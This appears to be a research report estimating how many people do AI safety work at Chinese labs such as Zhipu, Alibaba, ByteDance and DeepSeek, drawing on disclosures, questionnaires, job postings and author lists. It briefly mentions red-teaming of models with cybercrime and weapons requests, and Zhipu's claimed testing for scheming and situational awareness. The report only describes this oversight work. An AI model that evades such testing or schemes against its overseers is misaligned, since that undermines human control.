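Recent events count against the idea that DeepSeek and Moonshot are hiding safety staff. ByteDance advertised for ten safety researchers in October and, according to AsiaOne, presented the effort as a long-term investment. There is no report of the authorities objecting. DeepSeek published an advertisement for people to teach its model to attack software, which seems more sensitive than advertising a job making the model safer. Moonshot publicly announced its limits on hacking ability. A company willing to say publicly that it has made its model less dangerous has little reason to hide that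 it employs people to do that work.

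## Judging committees, pledges and company disclosures: Zhipu and Alibaba

Zhipu and Alibaba are listed companies, so they must tell investors something about how they are run. Zhipu describes two committees that deal with safety and has reported one team of at least ten people, but most of the work it describes is content compliance and data protection. Outsiders know much less about Alibaba, partly because it did not answer a questionnaire about safety teams.

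### Committees, teams and officers

An outsider needs different evidence for a safety committee, a safety team and an officer who can hold back a model, even though all three may appear on the same organisation chart.

Committee members usually have other full-time jobs, so a committee adds little or nothing to safety headcount. The best evidence that a committee does real work is a project it changed or refused, followed by its members' names and the dates it met. A committee of senior people can still matter more than a safety team if every model needs its approval to go ahead.

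A team counts toward safety headcount if its staff work on safety full-time. But in a staff table, ten people who maintain a list of banned words would look the same as ten people who test whether a model can help with biological weapons.

The clearest examples of an officer with power over releases are at American companies. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer who approves decisions to develop or deploy models, and its chief executive makes the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate. At Meta, either the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk decides whether to ask for more tests, require more safeguards or approve the release. These officers aren't fully independent, since a Chief AI Officer presumably wants the model released, but both companies have put on record who is responsible.

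For each of the three, it helps to record separately whether the company has announced it and whether anything shows that it works. "Unknown" should be a possible answer to both questions.

### Zhipu's committees

Zhipu listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in early 2026 and published its first *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) that April, covering 2025. The top body it describes is a board committee for strategy and sustainability, whose stated duties begin with overseeing business operations and include major investments. AI safety isn't a separate duty, but it could fall under the "material ESG risks" that the committee studies, because Zhipu counts technology ethics and AI security among its 22 material topics.

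The Science and Technology Ethics (Review) Committee is more involved with models, reviewing a model's development in advance and the model again before the service launches. This is the strongest power in the document, since a body that has to approve a model can presumably refuse. But in its account of the committee, Zhipu doesn't name the members, say how many models they have reviewed or give an example of a delay.

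The same committee also drafts service agreements, sets up complaint channels and arranges round-the-clock monitoring of public opinion. Its part-time members could not do all that themselves, so Zhipu must have staff who do it for them. The ethics chapter doesn't indicate which department those staff belong to.

Most of the safeguards in that chapter are for content compliance. Zhipu screens output against a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms. It gives mainstream media more weight in the training data to strengthen "positive values" and bases its data-labelling rules on the core socialist values. It also has a "Blue Team" that attacks Zhipu's own systems. In Chinese exercises the blue side often plays the attacker, so a search for "red team" could miss this group. Zhipu describes the Blue Team alongside the sensitive-term database, which suggests that the team tests content filters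 more than dangerous capabilities.

A few measures concern more severe harm. Zhipu's filters are meant to stop people from using its models for cyberattacks, and the company prohibits using its technology to develop lethal autonomous weapons. These measures restrict what customers may do, but they don't require anyone to assess the models' capabilities.

Zhipu's other committee, for security, compliance and technology assurance, has a chair, a deputy chair and three sub-committees, which cover data security, information security and personal information. The committee's policies also cover algorithm security and content security, but neither has its own sub-committee.

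There is better evidence that this committee is active. It has liaisons in every business line, and Zhipu trained them on 26 February and 7 August 2025. The training was small, with 32 attendances across the year's three data-security and privacy sessions. Liaisons presumably do this work alongside their main jobs, so they shouldn't be added to a safety headcount. In November Zhipu ran drills for a data leak, tampering with core data, a database break-in and a phishing attack. All four drills tested cybersecurity rather than the response to a model behaving dangerously.

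Zhipu's *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* describes alignment as a stage of training, not as a team. It places "post-training alignment" between pre-training and deployment, and describes using human feedback to make output conform to human values. The chapters on research, ethics and employees don't describe an alignment unit, so the people who do this work are probably ordinary model trainers.

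### Staff figures that need checking

Zhipu had 937 permanent employees at the end of 2025. Its chapter on employees breaks them down by sex, age, rank, education and region, but not by function, so it does not show how many worked on safety.

Some of Zhipu's staffing figures are inconsistent. Zhipu reports 445 departures in 2025 and a turnover rate of 28.64%, which it defines as departures divided by average headcount. That would make the average headcount about 1,550, but Zhipu gives only 937 permanent staff at year-end and 1,094 for the reporting period. Either one of the numbers is wrong or Zhipu used a definition it did not explain.

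Zhipu's training attendance figure seems to have been calculated by multiplication rather than counted. The company reports 40 training sessions and 37,480 attendances, which is exactly 40 times 937. For this to be a real count, all 937 people would have had to attend every session, including those who joined late in the year.

Neither error concerns safety, but they show that the company did not check the document carefully. The document's other round-number claims, such as "100% accuracy verification" of labelled data, also deserve caution.

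Zhipu planned to spend about 70% of the net proceeds from its share offering on research into general-purpose models, and to divide the rest equally among its model platform, partnerships and investments, and working capital. It did not list a separate amount for safety. Some of the 70% could go to safety research, but investors had no way to tell how much.

### Zhipu's answers to the questionnaire

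The Future of Life Institute's questionnaire is more useful on staffing than anything Zhipu has told investors, because the institute directly asks companies to list every team that works primarily on technical safety research. It also asks them to distinguish immediate product safety from longer-term research. In summer 2026 Zhipu listed only the Safety Center and described the center's work as immediate product safety.

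This is fairly good evidence that Zhipu had no separate team for longer-term safety research in mid-2026, and better evidence than a lack of job advertisements. The institute was going to grade the answers, so Zhipu had good reason to mention such a team if it had one. Individual researchers may still study alignment inside a general model team.

Another of Zhipu's answers suggests that somebody there works on frontier risks. The company told the Future of Life Institute that it has formal risk management for models used widely inside the company, though with looser requirements than for public release. It said this covers cyberattacks, automated AI research, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether it is being tested) and scheming (a model secretly pursuing its own aims). Testing for these risks goes well beyond blocking jailbreaks. The Safety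 Center may do more than Zhipu's description suggests, other staff may run the tests, or the company may do little of this testing in practice. Zhipu chose its answer from a list, so it gives little detail to help distinguish between these explanations.

Zhipu also ticked all five emergency measures on the form. They include a tested ability to withdraw a model worldwide within 12 hours, a live drill in the past year, and a written plan with a named incident commander and a duty roster. The incident commander is the closest thing in Zhipu's disclosures to an officer with authority over models, but responding after something has gone wrong is different from being able to delay a release. The form didn't ask for a description of the live drill, so it could be one of the four data-security drills from November or a separate exercise.

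The company skipped the 16-question section on whistleblowing. The institute found no public whistleblowing policy at Zhipu and notes that China has no legal framework to protect whistleblowers on AI safety. These gaps would weaken even a well-staffed safety team, because a tester whose manager ignores a dangerous result needs somewhere else to take it.

### Where Alibaba's safety staff sit

Alibaba did not answer the questionnaire in either edition. The summer index covers the split between its Qwen team and the group's security team in one line, with no names or numbers.

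Like ByteDance, Alibaba therefore has safety staff both inside and outside the team that builds its models. The index does not show whether the two teams work together or who decides when they disagree.

A third part of the group, the DAMO Academy research institute, has also done alignment research. It is separate from the Qwen team. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) describes a January 2025 DAMO paper on using debates between strong models to help a weaker model supervise them. One paper doesn't prove that DAMO has a permanent safety team, but a count of only the two teams in the index would leave out the researchers who wrote it.

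The index's comparison of safety teams lists both Alibaba and DeepSeek as "Not applicable". Neither company had answered the question about its teams, so these entries do not show that either company lacks safety staff.

The searches did not cover Alibaba's own sustainability reports, its technology-ethics bodies or the teams that build Qwen's safety models. Some of the contrast with Zhipu may therefore come from these gaps rather than from differences in what the two companies publish.

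### What the governance grades measure

The December 2025 grades below come from the earlier index by the Future of Life Institute, which grades companies on governance and accountability, among other things.

| | Zhipu | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Answered questionnaire, December 2025 | Yes | No |
| Answered questionnaire, summer 2026 | Yes, except whistleblowing | No |
| Governance grade, December 2025 | D | D+ |
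| Governance grade, summer 2026 | F | D- |
| Quality of whistleblowing policy, summer 2026 | 0.0 out of 10 | 0.5 out of 10 |

The company that answered still got the lower grade both times. At least for summer 2026, this is probably because of what the grade covers. One of its four indicators is about the company's legal structure, and the other three are about whistleblowing. Zhipu and Alibaba are both ordinary for-profit companies, so they differ on whistleblowing.

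Alibaba's half point comes from its code of ethics, which directs employees to report violations to a compliance officer and forbids retaliation against those who do. Alibaba filed the code with the American securities regulator in 2014, years before it had a language model. The governance grade is almost useless as a measure of safety staffing because it doesn't count safety staff or assess whether an ethics committee works.

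The fall in both companies' grades is also weak evidence that anything got worse. The panel shrank from eight reviewers to seven, some of its members changed, and each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator. Zhipu had disclosed more by the second edition, since its sustainability report came out before the institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June.

The institute nevertheless concluded that Zhipu had no clear governance structure. This criticism is fair on the question that matters most for safety, because Zhipu has not explained who would settle a disagreement over whether to release a model. Otherwise it seems harsh, since the company had just described two committees and their duties.

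### The rule that requires an ethics committee

On 2 April 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and nine other bodies issued the measures that made AI ethics committees compulsory. According to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, the measures cover universities and research institutes as well as companies, and the committees must review AI projects before they proceed. An earlier draft required committees only "where conditions permit", but the final version dropped that phrase.

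The rule weakens an ethics committee as evidence of a company's intentions. Suppose that before the rule, 60% of companies with a serious safety effort had a committee, and 30% of other companies did. Finding a committee would then have doubled the odds that a company was serious. Once every company has to have one, finding a committee doesn't change the odds.

Zhipu's committee is slightly better evidence than one set up later, because the company's board approved the report describing it on 27 March, six days before the final measures came out. But Zhipu was still under outside pressure, since the draft measures were already public and a company preparing to sell shares has its own reasons to show investors a well-organized set of committees.

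A committee may need few staff under the measures, because a company could comply with one that meets occasionally and pay an outside service centre to do the reviews. The centre may also carry out the extra expert review that some high-risk projects need, but it can't do both reviews for the same project.

Two state-linked institutes, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) and the China Electronics Standardization Institute, plan supporting standards, including one on the technical skills reviewers need. If those skills include testing models, companies that review their own projects may have to hire people who can do it, and the jobs could show up in advertisements. Until then, the number of projects a committee has rejected would be much better evidence than its existence.

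### The commitments signed by 17 companies

On 24 December 2024, 17 Chinese companies endorsed safety commitments launched by the AI Industry Alliance, an industry body that works closely with CAICT. Concordia AI names eight of them: Alibaba, Zhipu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, 01.AI, Baidu, Huawei and iFlytek. AI Frontiers adds Tencent. Neither names ByteDance or Moonshot, but eight signatories remain unnamed, so either company could be among them.

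Signatories to the commitments agreed to put resources into dedicated safety teams, carry out tests such as red-teaming, and advance research on frontier safety. In a revised version from July 2025, which the Future of Life Institute quotes, each company is asked to "designate a leader responsible for AI security and safety" and to set up specialised teams for risk assessment and governance.

The pledge's team requirement is easy to meet. The quoted passages set no minimum size for the teams and don't give their leader power to delay a release. "Security and safety" is probably another translation of *anquan*, in which case a company could argue that its head of cybersecurity and its content reviewers already satisfy the pledge. On that reading, Zhipu and almost any large internet company met the team requirement long ago, so meeting it doesn't show whether a company studies frontier risks.

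CAICT asked signatories to report by 15 March 2025 on how they were carrying out the commitments, including the structure of their safety teams, so that it could compile good practice for the industry. It also pointed them to the safety frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. The answers would be some of the best evidence anyone has collected on staffing at these companies. The commitments are voluntary, but ignoring CAICT could be unwise, and the answers may be more candid than public statements, because CAICT belongs to the ministry that led the ethics-review measures and is considering opening a review centre of its own.

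The public evidence on compliance is much weaker. AI Frontiers, writing after the July 2025 revision, still treated compliance as an open question. CAICT may have published a summary of the answers in Chinese, but the searches for this report did not cover that.

It is also unclear whether DeepSeek is still bound by the pledge. AI Frontiers reports that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from the second round. A year later, the Future of Life Institute listed DeepSeek, along with Zhipu and Alibaba, as having signed the July 2025 text. The institute may have carried over DeepSeek's earlier signature. Anyone who cites the pledge as evidence about a company should check which version that company signed.

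### Which statements carry legal risk

A company risks more by misleading investors than by breaking a voluntary pledge. In December 2025 Zhipu issued a stock-exchange notice under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology. The directors "collectively and individually accept responsibility" for the notice's accuracy, which gives them a personal reason to check it. However, the notice only lists the banks that would coordinate the share sale.

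The sustainability report is somewhere between a filing and a pledge. Zhipu prepared it under the exchange's listing rules, and the board approved it. The financial figures come from audited accounts, but much of the rest comes from company documents and internal statistics, which may be why nobody caught the strange turnover and training figures. A false number could embarrass the company and perhaps cause trouble with the exchange, but an investor would struggle to show that a wrong description of an ethics committee had cost them money.

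Legal risk makes a company careful about what it tells investors, but doesn't make it disclose more. A cautious lawyer would rather leave out the size of a safety team than defend a number that may soon be out of date. A filing that doesn't mention safety staff is therefore weak evidence that the company has none, while a specific number would be strong evidence that it has some.

The only staffing figure available for Zhipu is the "10+" people at its Safety Center, which comes from a questionnaire with little or no legal force. The figure is still fairly believable, because a company trying to impress the graders would have claimed more people or a grander task for them than product safety. Zhipu's claim to have ticked every box on emergency response deserves more doubt, because that answer was easy to give and helped its grade.

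The number would be stronger evidence if it appeared in the annual report of Knowledge Atlas Technology, which has chapters on corporate governance and on directors and senior management. If Zhipu ever gives someone the power to hold back a model, investors should expect to find that person's name in one of those chapters.

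## Estimating how many people do safety work

Researchers can estimate a company's safety headcount from hiring news, staff profiles and the author lists of papers, but each source misses different people. The estimates are rough even for OpenAI, where a simple count of safety job advertisements would have been about seven times too low.

### From openings to headcount

Over a given period, a team's headcount changes by:

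(openings × share filled) + transfers in − leavers

Openings are all the positions the company tries to fill during the period, not just those visible on a single day. Transfers in are people who move from other teams in the same company, as the Responsible AI staff did at Seed. Leavers include people who resign, are dismissed or move to another team.

An engineer who moves from another part of ByteDance into an advertised safety job can easily be double-counted, as both a filled opening and a transfer. The formula also gives only the change in headcount, so estimating the total requires a starting figure, which is missing for Seed's new department.

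Departures are usually the hardest term to observe, because companies advertise vacancies but not departures. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI fired three employees who say it punished them for being outspoken about safety. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information. Days earlier, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that David Robinson, who led transparency work on the safety team, had resigned. These departures made the news, but most don't. If OpenAI advertised for replacements, someone reading only its careers page would mistake those vacancies for growth.

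### How many advertised jobs lead to a hire

Companies leave many advertised jobs unfilled, and some companies never meant to fill them. The evidence on these "ghost jobs" is mostly from the United States, and much of it comes from businesses that sell services to job seekers or employers and benefit from publishing striking numbers.

The most quoted figure is that nearly one in three American job postings leads to no hire. *‘Ghost Job’ Postings Could Be the Reason You’re Not Getting Hired* (Shibu, 2025) traces it to MyPerfectResume, a CV-software company that compared official statistics on openings and hires. BambooHR's *The Phantom Job Market* covers the same analysis and adds that the gap was under 10% before the pandemic and is now close to 50% in the information sector, which includes software companies. The comparison can't show whether any particular job was filled, because the official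 survey counts openings on the last working day of a month and hires over the whole month.

Recruiters' own answers suggest a similar share. In a survey that Fortune (2024) reported, about 17% of recruiters said that up to three quarters of their postings weren't genuine, 21.5% said half, 36% said a quarter and 18% said less than a tenth. A crude average of these answers is a little over a third. The ABA Journal cites a finding that 40% of employers posted jobs in 2024 that they didn't intend to fill, but that is a share of employers, not of postings, so it would include an employer with one such posting among a hundred.

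Other studies treat all long-running postings as suspect. Clarify Capital's *Ghost Jobs Are Haunting the U.S. Job Market* flagged listings that had been up for 30 days or more, about one in seven of the 176,268 it collected in February 2026. This test works badly for senior researchers. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* was on the company's careers site in June 2026 and again in November, and OpenAI presumably did want alignment researchers. Hotfix, a technology job board, classed 49.5% of data-science postings as "ghosted" and found that AI and machine-learning jobs were among the slowest to close. It suggests that employers keep some of them open to collect promising candidates, but says its data can't prove this. SHRM, the American association for human-resources staff, quotes the more innocent explanation that some real jobs take a long time to fill and recruiters forget to take down the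 advertisement afterwards.

There seem to be no comparable figures for Chinese technology companies, but the American figures suggest that employers fill about 70% of advertised jobs in general and perhaps 50% of specialised AI jobs. ByteDance could fill a larger share of Seed's ten research openings, because it announced a specific number for a department that needs staff, and a deliberate ghost posting seems unlikely. But it wants leading researchers, who are scarce and slow to recruit. Five to ten hires within a year is a reasonable range.

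The other two terms widen the range considerably. In the table, the team starts with 20 people. That number and the numbers of transfers and leavers are invented.

| Over one year | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openings | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Share filled | 50% | 70% | 100% |
| Hires | 5 | 7 | 10 |
| Transfers in | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Leavers | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Change in headcount | 0 | +6 | +13 |

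A drive to hire ten people could therefore leave the team no larger, or add more people than the company advertised for. In the low case, the company hired five researchers, but five others left.

### What staff profiles miss

LinkedIn is the most convenient source of staff profiles, but its coverage of Chinese companies has a large gap. It closed its Chinese social network in 2021 and the jobs app that replaced it in 2023, so many employees in Beijing or Hangzhou have no profile, or have one they stopped updating when they came home from a foreign university. A ByteDance researcher in San Jose or Singapore is much more likely to have a current profile.

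Uneven LinkedIn coverage can greatly distort a headcount. Suppose, using invented rates, that LinkedIn covers 80% of a company's overseas safety staff and 15% of those in mainland China, and that a search finds eight people overseas and three on the mainland. The raw count is 11 people, mostly overseas. Dividing by the coverage rates gives ten people overseas and 20 on the mainland, or a team of about 30 with two thirds in mainland China. The mainland estimate is very sensitive to the assumed coverage rate. It would be 30 people at 10% coverage and ten at 30%.

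Maimai, a Chinese professional network, has much better coverage of mainland staff but is harder to search from abroad. Its anonymous forum, where employees discuss their companies, may offer leads about a reorganisation, but anonymous posts are not good enough evidence to add someone to a headcount.

Personal web pages and conference biographies are often more useful than either network. Researchers write them for other researchers, so they tend to describe a person's topics in some detail, which helps to distinguish alignment from content moderation. They cover mainland staff better than LinkedIn does, but mostly people who publish. Someone who tests models full-time before release may have nothing to put on a personal page and no reason to attend a conference.

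Job histories can also mislead. OpenAI tells applicants for its agent-safety job that they don't need experience in safety or alignment. Someone who took that job after years of ordinary model training would look like a capabilities researcher until they updated their profile, and perhaps even afterwards if they listed only "Member of Technical Staff".

Commercial workforce databases don't solve these problems. Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data drawn from online profiles, has separate entries for different parts of OpenAI. *How many employees work at OpenAI OpCo?* gives 464 people in December 2025, with an average salary of $75,500. *How many employees does OpenAI Foundation have?* gives 10,021 in June 2026 and classes the organisation as a financial-services company. The base pay in OpenAI's alignment advertisement starts at $295,000, so the OpCo entry probably describes the wrong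 people. Since Revelio Labs gets results like these for one of the best-known employers in the United States, any count it gives for a small team in Hangzhou deserves little trust.

### What author lists add

Author lists include staff in mainland China and abroad. The long reports released with new models are less helpful for counting safety staff, because most of their author lists give little information about who did what.

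The contributor lists in technical reports from four Chinese companies have no heading for safety. DeepSeek comes closest to naming contributors by role. Its December 2024 technical report on V3 sorts them into research and engineering, data annotation, and business and compliance. The compliance group may include people who file models with the regulator, but it presumably includes lawyers and administrators too. The report also marks people who have left the company, which makes it a rare public record of departures. Alibaba's report on Qwen3 and Zhipu's on GLM-4.5, both from 2025, separate core contributors from others, which shows how much people contributed but not what they worked on. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 has a single alphabetical list.

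ByteDance names individual authors for some papers but not others. On a page of publications from early 2025, ByteDance Seed lists 19 authors for a test of how well models fix software faults, but credits its report on an image generator only to the "Seed Vision Team". The page doesn't give contributors' roles for either paper.

The same page illustrates a problem with identifying people by name. A paper on a reasoning model lists "Lin Yan" among its 15 authors. With the surname first, as in Chinese, that is Yan Lin, the name of the head of Seed's safety department. If they are the same person, the head of safety has experience in training advanced models. But different Chinese names can look identical in the Latin alphabet, so the match isn't enough to identify the author.

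Papers on safety topics are a better place to look for safety staff, but an author may be an intern, a university partner or an engineer who helped with one experiment. The collector should therefore check each person's affiliation and then estimate how much of their time goes to safety. Someone who published four alignment papers in two years and nothing else probably works on safety full-time, but that is unlikely for someone with one safety paper among ten on speech recognition.

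Converting authors to full-time equivalents shows how the number of authors differs from the amount of work they do. Suppose a company has 30 authors on recent safety papers. Six work on safety all the time, nine work on it half the time and 15 give it a tenth of their time. Together they do the work of 12 full-time people (6 + 4.5 + 1.5). Either figure would be accurate, but comparing two companies requires using the same measure for both. The shares of time are guesses, so it's best to publish them with the result.

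### Combining two incomplete lists

The arithmetic ecologists use to estimate how many fish live in a lake can also estimate how many people do safety work from two lists of staff. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch.

Suppose that a search of profiles finds 24 safety staff at a company, a search of papers finds 30, and 12 people are on both lists. That makes 42 different people (24 + 30 − 12). To estimate how many are on neither list, start with the 30 people found through papers. Twelve of them, or 40%, have profiles. If profiles cover 40% of all the company's safety staff, then the 24 people with profiles are 40% of the total, and the total is 60. In general:

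estimated total = (number on list A × number on list B) / number on both

Here that is 24 × 30 / 12 = 60, which leaves 18 people on neither list.

The calculation assumes that people who publish are no more likely than their colleagues to have a public profile. They probably are more likely, because they go to conferences and want other researchers to find them. If so, 40% is too high for everyone else and the estimate of 60 is too low.

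The size of the error depends on the colleagues who don't publish. The profile search found 12 of them (24 − 12). If 40% of such people have profiles, there are 30 of them, but if fewer do, there must be more people behind the same 12 profiles:

| Share of non-publishing staff with a profile | Non-publishing staff | Real total |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30 | 60 |
| 20% | 60 | 90 |
| 10% | 120 | 150 |

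All three totals fit the two lists equally well, so the lists alone can't show which is right. A collector could narrow the range by finding some non-publishing staff through a third source, perhaps conference programmes or press reports, and checking how many of them have profiles.

Some mistakes make the estimate too high instead. If someone's name is in Chinese characters on a profile and in the Latin alphabet on a paper, the collector may miss the match. Missing three of the 12 matches would raise the estimate from 60 to 80. Leaving former employees and interns on the lists also inflates it. Another mistake is to match LinkedIn profiles, which mostly belong to people abroad, with papers written mostly in Beijing. The two lists would have few people in common whatever the size of the team.

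Even if the two lists were independent, chance would give these numbers a usual 95% range of roughly 42 to 75. The method hardly works for a team of five to ten people, which is CMLKevin and Sun's figure per company. With four people on one list and five on the other, an overlap of two gives an estimate of ten and an overlap of one gives 20, so one missed match would double the estimate. For teams that small, it is better to report the number of different people found as a minimum.

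### Testing the method on OpenAI

OpenAI is a good test case because it puts safety in its job titles and because Zico Kolter, who chairs its safety and security committee, has given a figure for its safety staff. *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), an entry in a live blog of the court case between Elon Musk and Sam Altman, reports what he told the court that spring. His account covered the teams for safety systems, preparedness, alignment and model policy, and others that carry out investigations.

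In March 2026, the OpenAI page on the job board of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, listed only 30 open roles in AI safety, policy and security. Using that count as an estimate of OpenAI's safety staff would have been too low by a factor of nearly seven. The true gap is probably larger, since the 30 roles include policy and security jobs and Kolter's list of teams doesn't mention cybersecurity.

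Using the postings to judge a particular team could have led to a worse mistake. *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter analysis of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, found that OpenAI's alignment team wasn't publicly hiring and that the company's safety openings were in traditional security. The newsletter correctly noted that the team existed, but it took the lack of openings as further evidence that OpenAI was retreating from safety, alongside public signs such as the closure of its Superalignment team. By June OpenAI was advertising for alignment researchers, in a posting that invited both engineers and scientists. The earlier lack of alignment openings was therefore a poor guide to the team's future.

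Individual advertisements are also a poor basis for estimating a team's size. OpenAI has advertised at least eight jobs with safety or alignment in the title or team name. *Researcher, Safety Oversight* and *Researcher, Misalignment Research* are each for one senior researcher, but the first is on an existing team and the second is on a team that the company was still building in June. The first team may have had a dozen members and the second almost none. The person hired as *Program Manager, Safety* would run the safety review process, and so would count as safety staff but not as a researcher.

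The share of postings gives a much better estimate than their number. Denain and Hutcheson found that 21 chip-design jobs made up 3% of OpenAI's listings in early March, which implies about 700 listings. The 30 safety, policy and security roles were therefore about 4.3% of the total. Later that month, *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026) reported the company's growth plan, which other press accounts described as an increase from about 4,500 to 8,000 people. Multiplying 4.3% by 4,500 gives 193, close to Kolter's 200.

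Some of this is luck, because the 3% is rounded. The listings could have numbered anywhere from 600 to 840, which would put the estimate between about 160 and 225. 80,000 Hours and Kolter also defined safety work differently, and one success doesn't show that the method is reliable. Still, there is good reason to expect the share of postings that are for safety jobs to be a better guide than their raw number. Large and small companies differ enormously in how many people they employ per advertisement, and dividing by all the postings removes much of that difference. Applying the calculation to a Chinese company would require a full snapshot of its postings, with the safety jobs sorted by duties.

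OpenAI's growth plan also shows why the number of openings in the headcount formula can't come from a single snapshot of listings. The company planned to add about 3,500 people by the end of the year and had about 700 listings in March, which is five new people per listing, not counting replacements for those who left. Some listings cover several hires, and new ones appear as old ones close. If safety jobs followed the same pattern, the 30 roles would correspond to about 150 additional people.

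The five-to-one ratio doesn't apply to Seed's notice, which already gives the number of people. OpenAI has roughly seven safety staff per advertised role, but that doesn't mean Seed has about 70 because it advertised for ten. A department that is just starting will have far fewer people per opening than one that has been hiring for years.

The definition of safety work can affect an estimate more than any of these calculations. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) in August that the company had once had about 30 people working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most tasks), and that departures had reduced them to about 16. Kolter's figure of 200, from less than two years later, is about twelve times as high. Most of the difference probably comes from his broader definition, which includes people who work on guardrails,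 write rules for how models behave and investigate misuse.

Industry-wide totals can also leave "safety" undefined. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimated that the safety staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI might fit on one transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error* gives the underlying count as about 373 of more than 11,000 people at those companies, or 3.4%, and criticises it for not defining "safety". Using 3.4% as a benchmark for Chinese companies would be a mistake without knowing whether it includes content moderators, who could easily outnumber the alignment researchers at ByteDance.

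### Publishing totals, not names

Estimating headcount produces a list of named people, which should stay private. Most of them are junior employees who never chose to represent their company's safety policy. Publishing their names in one place could bring them unwanted attention from recruiters, journalists, their employer or the authorities. A researcher whose employer dislikes publicity may also delete a useful personal page in response.

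A total without names is enough for nearly every purpose. An estimate such as "between 12 and 25 people, mostly in Beijing" answers the question a policymaker or journalist is likely to ask. Very small groups need more care, because a description such as "one interpretability researcher in Singapore" identifies someone almost as surely as a name does. A broader count, such as "fewer than five outside mainland China", is safer. It is reasonable to name department heads whom the company or the press has already named, such as Yan Lin at Seed.

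The collector should also use only what people have made public, and should not create a false account or pose as a recruiter to learn more. China's Personal Information Protection Law allows reasonable use of information that people have published about themselves, unless they object. Deleting the names after the count makes the work harder for others to check, but before then a second researcher can repeat the count from the same sources and publish only the difference between the two totals.

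## Checking staffing signals against publications and outside tests

Even a good headcount estimate does not show what the staff have accomplished. Publications and outside tests of the models help to show this, and for these five companies they often do not match the staffing evidence. DeepSeek has no known safety postings, yet in 2026 it commissioned an independent test of one of its models. ByteDance has the most clearly defined safety department of the five, but the department has no known publications.

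### How the two kinds of evidence differ

| | Staffing signals | Publications |
|---|---|---|
| **What they measure** | Work the company intends to do or has assigned to somebody | Work that somebody finished and the company released |
| **Delay** | Appear months before any results | Appear months or years after the hiring |
| **Cost of faking** | Very low for a posting, higher for a department with a named head | Low for a policy document, high for an experiment that others can rerun |
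| **What they miss** | Safety work inside general jobs, referrals, contractors | Private tests, reports to regulators, abandoned projects |
| **Repeatability** | Poor once postings disappear, unless somebody saved them | Good, though readers may disagree about which papers count |

The delay can make staffing signals and publications seem to conflict when they don't. A researcher who joins Seed's safety department in early 2027 might publish a first paper late that year, so ByteDance's publications in 2026 mostly reflect the staff it had in 2025. Conversely, when a safety team leaves, its papers stay online and the company's record still looks healthy.

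Policy documents are the easiest publications to produce without the staff to carry them out. In summer 2026, the Future of Life Institute gave the published safety framework of Elon Musk's xAI a D, slightly better than the D- it gave Zhipu and Alibaba, but found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. The team's leader had left by December 2025, according to *The problem with DeepSeek*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. Ranking companies by their frameworks would put xAI ahead of Zhipu, which reports a safety team of ten or more.

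Experimental results are harder to fake than job postings, particularly for open-weight models, which anyone can download and test. Nobody outside a company can check whether an advertised job led to a hire, but if the company reports that its model refuses 95% of dangerous requests, a university group can check the figure within days.

Publications also miss private testing. For example, a Chinese developer must run filing tests before launching a chatbot but need not publish the results. A lack of published results is therefore very weak evidence that a company does no content-compliance testing. It is better evidence that a company does no testing for frontier risks, which the filing tests don't have to cover.

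### What the five companies publish

SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, made the broadest count, reviewing 857 models that nine Chinese developers, including all five covered here, released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the firm could match a published safety result to 31 of them. Only nine models had results available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 models, and the remaining 13 had some disclosure but no model-specific result.

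The 3.6% figure depends on its denominator, as does a safety share of job postings. The nine companies released about 17 models each per year, so the total presumably includes many small or specialised versions. A company that tests its main model thoroughly and then releases nine smaller versions would score 10%. The share for leading models is probably higher than 3.6%. The number of models with results by launch is more worrying, at an average of one per company in almost six years.

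Some of the published results took much more work than others. Zhipu's 2025 report on GLM-4.5 gives scores on SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as offensiveness, privacy and mental health. One engineer could run that test in a day. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 has a short section on red-teaming. The company used an existing tool, Promptfoo, to attack its own model and models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, including with requests about cybercrime and chemical and biological weapons. This took more effort, but it measured whether the models would refuse, which is easier than measuring whether their help would be useful to a criminal.

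In 2025, Alibaba's Qwen team published a larger piece of work, Qwen3Guard, a family of models that label prompts and answers as safe, unsafe or controversial. Other developers can use it as a filter. Its categories range from violence to politically sensitive topics, so it serves content compliance at least as much as alignment. The Future of Life Institute also credits Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency towards misaligned behaviour. These and the DAMO Academy's paper on using debate to supervise stronger models probably make Alibaba's safety output the most varied of the five.

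DeepSeek published safety results for its R1 model in the journal *Nature* in September 2025, eight months after releasing the model. It rated R1 moderately safe on its own, about level with a 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and safer with an external risk-control system. According to *Nature*'s news report on the paper, DeepSeek added detail about safety in response to reviewers' comments. DeepSeek evidently had people who could run these tests, but it might have published less without the reviewers.

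The searches found no comparable safety section from ByteDance. This is weak evidence, because they did not include a check of each Seed paper and model report.

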